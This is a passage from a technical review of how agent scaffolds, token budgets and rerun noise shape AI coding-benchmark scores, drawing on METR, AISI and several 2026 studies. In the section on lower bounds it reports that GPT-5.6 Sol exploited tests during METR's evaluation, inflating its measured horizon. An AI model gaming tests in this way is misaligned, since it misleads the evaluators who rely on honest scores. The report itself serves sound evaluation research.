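|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |

FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. Terminal-Bench's gain looks small because its token budget rose by only 37%. Per doubling, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

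These scores count a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so they are closer to coverage than to a resolve rate. On the two coding benchmarks, the chance to submit again had a larger effect than the extra tokens. From the first submission to the last, the cumulative score rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench.

Token budgets affect time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates that tasks taking a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI measures an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose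 from about 2 hours to 14.

The limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget for years can therefore underestimate both the latest model's horizon and the rate of progress.

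METR quadrupled the token limit for Opus 4.5 and it made almost no difference, and AISI acknowledges that its cybersecurity results may not hold for all software tasks. Evaluators can check whether a higher limit would help by plotting the score against tokens used, as both organisations do. If the score is still rising at the limit, the evaluator has stopped too early.

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so single runs are affordable even with large budgets, but a full evaluation needs many of them. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, because few runs succeed, and rises again at large ones, because money is spent continuing runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for judging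 what an ordinary user would pay for. A safety evaluator may need a larger budget, because a determined attacker might pay more for a rare success.

### What evaluators are asked to do

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers elicitation in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the amount of computation during the test.

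Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute also compared the clause with what developers do. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found flexible token limits in the cybersecurity evaluations and results from five attempts in some others. A sample safety policy on METR's website, written for developers with less advanced systems, commits them to trying several scaffolds in agent evaluations to avoid underestimating the model.

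METR (2024) gives more detailed advice in its elicitation guidelines. The evaluator should start with the best available scaffold and at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage a long history. The evaluator then improves the agent on development tasks, runs it on separate test tasks, and sorts the remaining failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability and have an easy, general fix. Examples are a scaffold that cuts off the instructions, or a model that waits for a user's approval. The evaluator should fix these even when they first appear in the test.
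- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to reduce them on the development tasks but let them count in the test.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. The evaluator can either correct these in the test or address them beforehand and let the rest count.

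By this standard, the correct answers rejected for extra spaces in Jurkovic's test were spurious failures. Any run that GPT-5 ended early by addressing an absent user was probably one too. Jurkovic fixed only the first kind, so Codex might have scored slightly higher with both fixed. METR based the three groups on experience and, when it published the guidelines, had not tested whether they behave as described.

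METR also recommends a safety margin to allow for ability that the developer, or someone who steals the model's weights, could later bring out with more training, prompts or tools. The 2024 experiment suggests that the margin should depend on the model's training. A scaffold added only 8 points to the score of a model with good post-training, but a model tested before post-training could later gain 26 points or more.

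At the end, the evaluators should state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that they think their margin is large enough. METR suggests checking such statements by having another team try to beat the score. Jurkovic's test resembles that check, with the native scaffolds in place of another team's work.

### How close a score comes to the limit

If the grading is sound, a success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up. A failure may be due to the model, the scaffold or the budget. Write $S(s,b)$ for a model's expected score in scaffold $s$ with budget $b$. A test in scaffold $s_0$ with budget $b_0$ measures one value out of many, and

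$$S(s_0,b_0)\le\max_{s,b}S(s,b)$$

so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from random error. Cheating can break this rule. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct and detected more exploitation of the tests than in any other public model it had run in that scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting the cheating attempts as successes pushed the horizon beyond the range that METR considers reliable. Those successes did not show that the model could do the tasks as intended.

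A lower bound is probably close to the true limit when scaffolds of different designs score no higher, a larger budget adds little, and the remaining failures seem to reflect the model's own limits. METR has the first two kinds of evidence for Opus 4.5. But none of the scaffolds it compared makes several complete attempts and picks the best, a method that raised the scores of earlier Claude models on SWE-bench Verified by 5 to 8 points.

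How close the bound needs to be depends on its use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimates for recent models are closer to four months. A scaffold that halves the horizon therefore makes a model look roughly four to seven months less advanced. That matters little for a trend over several years if the loss is about the same for every model. It matters more for a safety decision when the model is near a threshold. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards at a horizon of 16 hours, and a better scaffold might double the measured horizon. A model measured at 2 hours is still well below the threshold, but one measured at 10 hours could already be past it.

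## Swapping production scaffolds compared with rerunning one

METR found no significant difference between the native scaffolds and its own, but its data could not rule out a moderate one. In October 2026, Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects a score more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the bash-only successor to SWE-agent.

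### How much a rerun changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks each token) ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely next token, but the scores still varied because rounding and the way a server groups requests can change which token ranks highest.

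A tiny change early in a run can decide the outcome, because the agent reads its own earlier output at every step. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a Django task. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, and later inserted the new method in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory and solved the task.

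Suppose a scaffold's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 0.05 threshold. Each scaffold then needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 points, this means 2 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 9 runs for 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. The formula covers only the randomness between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Whether a difference would also appear on other tasks depends on how many tasks the set contains.

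Hardware can also change scores, and rerunning on the same machine won't reveal this. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 6 points higher with unlimited resources than when the system killed any container that exceeded the task's specification. Extra resources mainly prevented crashes up to three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they let the agent use heavier methods, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used the same method to set the resources for version 4.0 of their benchmark.

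### Seven models in three scaffolds

Liu and Han divided the 492 Verified tasks that worked offline into two sets. The hard set has 45 tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. The large set has the other 447, of which 445 gave usable results. They ran all seven models on the hard set and four of them on the large set. The agents' network access was limited to the model and a mirror of software packages.

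The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved, with one number per run. Technical faults reduced two of the runs to 43 and 44 tasks.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
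| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each of the three scaffolds has the highest average on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for the highest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds differ by more than 1.5 points, and none of these differences is significant. Some gaps vanished in the second run. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 in the second.

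Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard set, rerunning the same scaffold flipped a median of 13% of the tasks, about 6 of 45. Changing the scaffold also flipped a median of 13%, while changing the model flipped a median of 26%.

Equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they may seem. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances of solving a task in scaffolds A and B. The expected flip rate after a change of scaffold, minus the average flip rate of reruns of A and B, is

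$$\big[p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)\big]-\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]=(p_A-p_B)^2$$

The equal rates suggest that there is no large group of tasks that one scaffold reliably solves and another reliably fails. They are weak evidence about whether one scaffold has a small advantage across all tasks. If scaffold A raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points on every task, switching scaffolds would change the outcome on only 1 percentage point more of the tasks than rerunning the same scaffold.

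Liu and Han also found no evidence that one scaffold consistently wins on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, two scaffolds got different results on the same task in both runs in 12 cases. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of them, about what chance would produce. But this test could have detected only a strong pattern. Even when Liu and Han compared the two models instead of two scaffolds, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases, which is not significant either.

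### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

McNemar's test can give a significant result only if the two runs have different outcomes on at least six tasks, and with exactly six, all must favour the same scaffold. On the hard set, the outcomes of two runs differ on about six tasks on average, and often on fewer. Liu and Han calculate that, at that rate, no difference between two single runs has the usual 80% chance of being detected, and a true difference of 13 points has only about a 50% chance. With the 445 tasks of the large set, a difference of about 5 points has an 80% chance.

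Some advertised gains are smaller than that. Zhipu AI claims that its scaffold, ZCode, scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same Zhipu model. Running each scaffold once on 445 tasks would usually fail to detect a true difference of that size, and could easily show a gap that large by chance if there were no true difference.

The next table gives the differences in resolve rate on the large set, in points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first scaffold named had the higher resolve rate.

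| Model | Claude Code vs mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

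In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference in either direction is unlikely. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, but a single model could still score a few points higher in one scaffold than in the other. Liu and Han planned a margin of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the large set had run, but the intervals don't depend on that choice.

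Even on 445 tasks, a single run can suggest a scaffold effect that another run does not show. In the second run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which is significant after correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.024). In the first run they were 0.2 points apart, and over both runs the difference is not significant.

### Two exceptions that point in opposite directions

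OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is too large to be rerun noise. The most likely cause is its limit of 32,000 tokens per reply. In 34 of its 447 attempts, the last reply hit that limit, and 33 of those attempts failed, most of them without changing a file. Claude Code's replies hit a limit in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the limit.

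The cut-off replies seem to explain about half of OpenCode's deficit. Excluding tasks where either scaffold in a comparison stopped at a limit or lost its run to a fault reduces the deficit to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. When Liu and Han raised the reply limit to 131,000 tokens on the 73 tasks where cut-offs had occurred, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a suggestive but not statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.08).

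OpenCode's deficit was also partly due to bad luck. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off reply or without changing a file. OpenCode solved them 58.5% of the time with the same setup, and 63.4% of the time when it asked the model to continue. An earlier run of OpenCode, without its search program installed, trailed the other two scaffolds by 6 to 7 points on the large set. A deficit therefore recurs, but its exact size is uncertain.

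With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored highest on the hard set. It solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points. The cause is unknown, and the lead shrinks to under 2 points on the large set. The hard-set lead is also the largest of 21 comparisons, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. Its consistency over two runs makes it credible, but the evidence is weaker than for the deficit with Qwen3.8-27B.

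The choice of models affected what the study found. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes the study's first version, which compared the three scaffolds with five models. OpenCode's deficit was the only scaffold effect distinguishable from noise there. The DeepSeek lead appeared only when Liu and Han added two more models.

### Opposite effects on two kinds of task

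An average can also hide differences between kinds of task. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, then tested both models in deepagents, an independent scaffold that works with models from any company. The 80 tasks came from private company code and recent programming contests, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every task twice.

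Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its native scaffold than in deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to 6.9). For Opus 4.8, the small average combines two much larger differences:

| Tasks | Native scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 |
| 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 |

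If contest tasks make up a share $w$ of the test, the native scaffold's expected advantage is $-9.0(1-w)+23.7w$ points. In this test $w$ is 24%, so the two effects nearly cancel. With equal numbers of contest and other tasks, the native scaffold would lead by about 7 points. An evaluator could therefore make either scaffold look better by changing the mix of tasks.

The pattern needs replication. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and the contest set is small. The difference between the two effects has a *p*-value of 0.003, but neither effect is clearly significant alone (*p* = 0.06 and 0.09). GPT-5.5 did not show the same pattern, though it solved every contest task in both scaffolds, so neither could have scored higher on that set.

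Time limits may also have affected the result. With Opus 4.8, 32 of deepagents' 160 attempts reached the 20-minute limit, compared with one of the native scaffold's. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct patch, and some of the others might have succeeded with more time.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Scaffolds differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, the most expensive scaffold in Liu and Han's runs cost 3.2 to 4.0 times as much per task as the cheapest. With Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set it was 3%.

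A scaffold's token use depends on three things. The first is the preamble, the instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends with every model call. The others are how much of the conversation it keeps and how many steps the model takes. The table shows averages per task for GLM-5.3-Flash:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, tokens | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
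| Steps | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Input per step, tokens | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
| Total input, million tokens | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Cost in first run, yuan | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

Over 88 steps, Claude Code's preamble adds up to about 1.5 million tokens, which accounts for nearly half of the gap in total input between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Most of the rest comes from the history. Liu and Han infer that Claude Code resends the model's earlier reasoning with each call. Tool results were about the same size in all three scaffolds.

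A short preamble doesn't guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104, and mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more per task (1.02 yuan compared with 0.98). The cost of rereading a growing history at each extra step outweighed the saving from the short preamble.

It can be hard to tell whether a more expensive scaffold is worth its price. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code, the more expensive scaffold, succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at hard tasks and OpenCode in 36, a difference that may be due to chance. If the difference is real, each of the five extra successes cost about 25 yuan, compared with an average of 1.36 yuan per success for OpenCode.

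A tight token budget can also separate scaffolds that otherwise score about the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 83% in all three scaffolds in its first run on the large set. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores, counting every attempt that had written more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. The agents were not told about this limit while working, so a real cap might produce smaller differences.

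In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) report that scaffolds differed far more in token use than in resolve rate. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once each in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks. For each model, resolve rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, or at most four tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

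The factor of 40 is probably an accounting error. With Qwen, Goose's reported total works out to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is too few for a model that processes its instructions and the conversation again at every turn, so Goose's counter probably omits most of these repeated tokens. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands, which share a reporting method, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

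Arjmandi found a counting error of this kind in his own work. Agent software varies in whether its input count includes cached tokens, which the model has read before and rereads at a discount. The deepagents count already included them, but his program added them again, so a run with 1,000 input tokens could appear to have 1,950. After the correction, deepagents costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native scaffold for Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.5. But 58 of the Claude runs left no usage record, and the true ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

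HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that Dickson describes, provides better evidence that costs vary more than scores. It ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and the minimal agent Pi on 60 tasks, three times each. Changing the scaffold moved resolve rates by only a few points but multiplied costs.

### Whether stronger models need their native scaffold less

Ramp, a business-software company, tested models both in their native scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only bash. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results for 13 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability. The table shows the three models that lost the most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost the least:

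| Model | Index | Native | Generic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Models with higher index scores tended to lose less, but the index accounts for only 30% of the variation in the losses ($R^2$ = 0.304, *p* = 0.051). With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

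How far a model's score drops without its native scaffold may depend more on its training than on its general ability. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. OpenAI's models had two of the three largest drops, while Anthropic's had the two best results in the generic scaffold. Developers may differ in how closely they fit their models to their own tools, but a comparison of 13 models can't separate that from general ability.

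Other results confirm that some strong models do well without their native scaffold. On the hard set, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Liu and Han also tested the earlier Opus 5 in altered versions of Claude Code. It solved 34 to 37 hard tasks without the editing tools, without the shell, or in a release from a year earlier, compared with 35 or 36 in the unmodified version. The old release cost less than half as much to run, largely because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default.

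None of these results tests whether weaker models depend more on their native scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line agent, within the range of its results in the other three scaffolds. Ramp's losses of 9 to 10 points are larger than any difference Liu and Han found between mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code on the large set, but Liu and Han tested no GPT or Grok models. A developer's own scaffold may therefore still matter for some models, including strong ones such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

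### Where the result applies

Liu and Han compared three mature, widely used scaffolds, but a less suitable scaffold can still lower a model's score substantially. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in their small research scaffold and 34.9% in another, R2E-Gym. That 28.6-point gap is too large to be rerun noise.

The models also had plenty of room in their context windows. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed a window of 131,000 tokens on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one run. Another scaffold solved only three of those 11, so the overflows had little effect on mini-SWE-agent's score. Lewis found large gains from managing the history with much smaller windows, as did Fan and colleagues.

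Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Liu and Han tested two other kinds of work, using only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals exclude any difference between scaffolds above 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next, and differences of up to about 5 points remain possible.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also close to the ceiling. On the large set, 391 tasks have results for it in all three scaffolds. All three solved 358 of them and none solved 15, so the scaffolds' results differed on only 18. Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by only 2 points, but its odds of success were about 1.4 times as high. If that ratio held on harder tasks where mini-SWE-agent scored 50%, Claude Code would lead by about 9 points. The hard set shows no such lead, but its 45 tasks are too few to rule one out.

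## Dividing a benchmark score between the model and the scaffold

Readers use agent scores to answer three questions, each of which needs its own kind of test. They may want to know how several models compare in the same scaffold, what a single model can do at its best, or how well a product works, such as Claude Code with a certain model.

### Three questions and the tests that answer them

To compare models, an evaluator runs them all in the same scaffold with the same budget, as SWE-bench does on its bash-only leaderboard. The resulting ranking holds for that scaffold, but it can underrate a model that is poorly suited to it, and it doesn't measure how well a model would perform in a product with other tools.

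To find out what a model can do, the evaluator tries several scaffolds, raises the budget until the score levels off, and reports the best result. These scores are a poor basis for ranking models because evaluators rarely put equal effort into each model. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the others. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result, and ordinary users may not have the setup that produced it.

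To judge a product, the evaluator runs it as the company ships it and records the version, but this doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model. EVMBench, a security benchmark for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), mostly paired each model with its developer's scaffold. If Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex, either the model or the scaffold could be responsible. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) separates the two by running three models in each of three scaffolds. It leaves its other models out of this comparison because they didn't run reliably in OpenCode or had no native scaffold.

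### Splitting the variation in a grid of scores

When several models have each run in several scaffolds, variance decomposition can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues, who argue against comparing agents without disclosing their scaffolds, had three models attempt 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no context compression and no retries after tool errors. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the model's work at every step and could return to earlier states.

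| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The decomposition treats each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{model effect} + \text{scaffold effect} + \text{remainder}$$

GLM-5.1's average is almost equal to the overall average, and the full scaffold's is about 5 points above it. If the two effects just added up, GLM-5.1 would score about 63% in the full scaffold. It scored 65.5%, and the extra 2 points or so are the remainder, a mixture of model-scaffold interaction and chance. To get each effect's share of the variation, we square it, add up the squares over all nine scores, and divide by the total for all three. The scaffold accounts for 88%, the model for 3% and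 the remainder for 9%.

If results for individual tasks are available, we can also calculate how much of the variation the tasks explain. Dan and colleagues did this for their three models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share was nine times the scaffold's, whereas in the grid above the scaffold's share was about thirty times the model's.

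### Why the shares depend on what the evaluator picks

The two results are compatible, because the shares depend on which models and scaffolds the evaluator chose. The scaffold's share is larger, and the model's smaller, when the models are similar and the scaffolds very different. Zhang and colleagues picked three models close together on a leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, while Dan and colleagues used three finished scaffolds.

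Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that leaderboards matter mostly for models of similar strength, and they don't claim that their result is universal. For each pair of models and each pair of scaffolds, they also checked whether switching scaffolds reversed the models' order, and it did in six of nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

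*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite impression. It tested agents on professional work taken from projects that specialists had already completed. In one task, the agent must use video-editing software to replace the green background behind a filmed bird. GPT-5.5 fully solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of the 152 public tasks across five scaffolds, a spread of 4.9 points. In the OpenClaw scaffold, 14 models fully solved between 4.3% and 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that, among well-engineered systems, the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

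Part of that factor comes from comparing 14 models with only five scaffolds, since a larger group tends to have a wider range. The standard deviations are 4.8 points for the models and 1.9 for the scaffolds, a ratio of 2.5. If the comparison includes only the five best models, their spread is 7.0 points, 1.4 times that of the scaffolds. The result also depends on using GPT-5.5 to compare the scaffolds, as other pairs of scores from the same study show:

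| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1%, Droid | 24.0%, Codex | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2%, Claude Code | 20.4%, Cursor | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 105 Linux tasks | 9.0%, OpenHands | 16.7%, Claude Code | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2%, Codex | 20.5%, OpenClaw | 13.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.6 points in OpenClaw and by 16.8 points in Codex, where its score is more than three times as high. How much better GPT-5.5 appears therefore depends heavily on the scaffold.

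The scaffold can matter even more for very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. On the paper's 18 tasks, a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters averaged 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other scaffolds. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the budget was at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks the files and does not let the model finish if they fail. Wang and Huang tested their own product on their own tasks, which may exaggerate the gap, but a model that stops this early clearly depends on its scaffold.

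### Agreement between scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied variance decomposition to much more data from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks, using 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. The tasks come from nine benchmarks, covering areas such as web browsing, customer service and scientific programming. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, usually including a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark.

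Their measure of agreement, called inter-scaffold reliability, estimates the correlation between models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. A value of 1 would mean that the scaffolds order the models identically, and 0 that one scaffold's ranking is no guide to the other's. The table gives the lowest and highest values. If model effects follow a normal distribution, as the analysis assumes, a reliability of $\rho$ also implies a chance of $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$ that two randomly chosen models keep their order when the scaffold changes:

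| Benchmark | Reliability | 95% interval | Chance of keeping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 0.151 | 0.004 to 0.577 | 55% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.852 | 0.631 to 0.947 | 82% |

Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live websites, such as finding used Audis and sorting them by price. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team added it in September 2025, partly to find out whether the scaffold affects web browsing. The reliability estimate uses 13 models and two scaffolds, and only ten of the models ran in both, so the interval is wide. The true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

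CORE-Bench Hard has the highest agreement even though one model's score there nearly doubled in Claude Code. A scaffold that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, and models of very different strength usually keep their order even if the scaffold helps some more than others. In the leaderboard team's posts, GPT-OSS scores 11% and DeepSeek V3 scores 18%, far below the Claude models. Models with similar scores can still change places, as the calculation of the interaction on CORE-Bench showed.

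Adding tasks does little to make such rankings more dependable. With $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ that of the model-scaffold interaction, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ that of the interaction between tasks and models, and $\sigma_e^2$ what remains. More tasks shrink the last two terms but not $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. If those figures assume a single scaffold, as their closeness to 0.151 suggests, averaging each model over five scaffolds would raise it to about 0.47.

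The same data give a very reliable ranking of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which combination to use without reliably showing which model is better.

Hardy and colleagues also analysed all nine benchmarks together. The next table gives some of the standard deviations they found, in log-odds of success. A value of 0.8 means that a typical difference multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.2.

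| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Task and model interaction | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Task and scaffold interaction | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Model and scaffold interaction | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |

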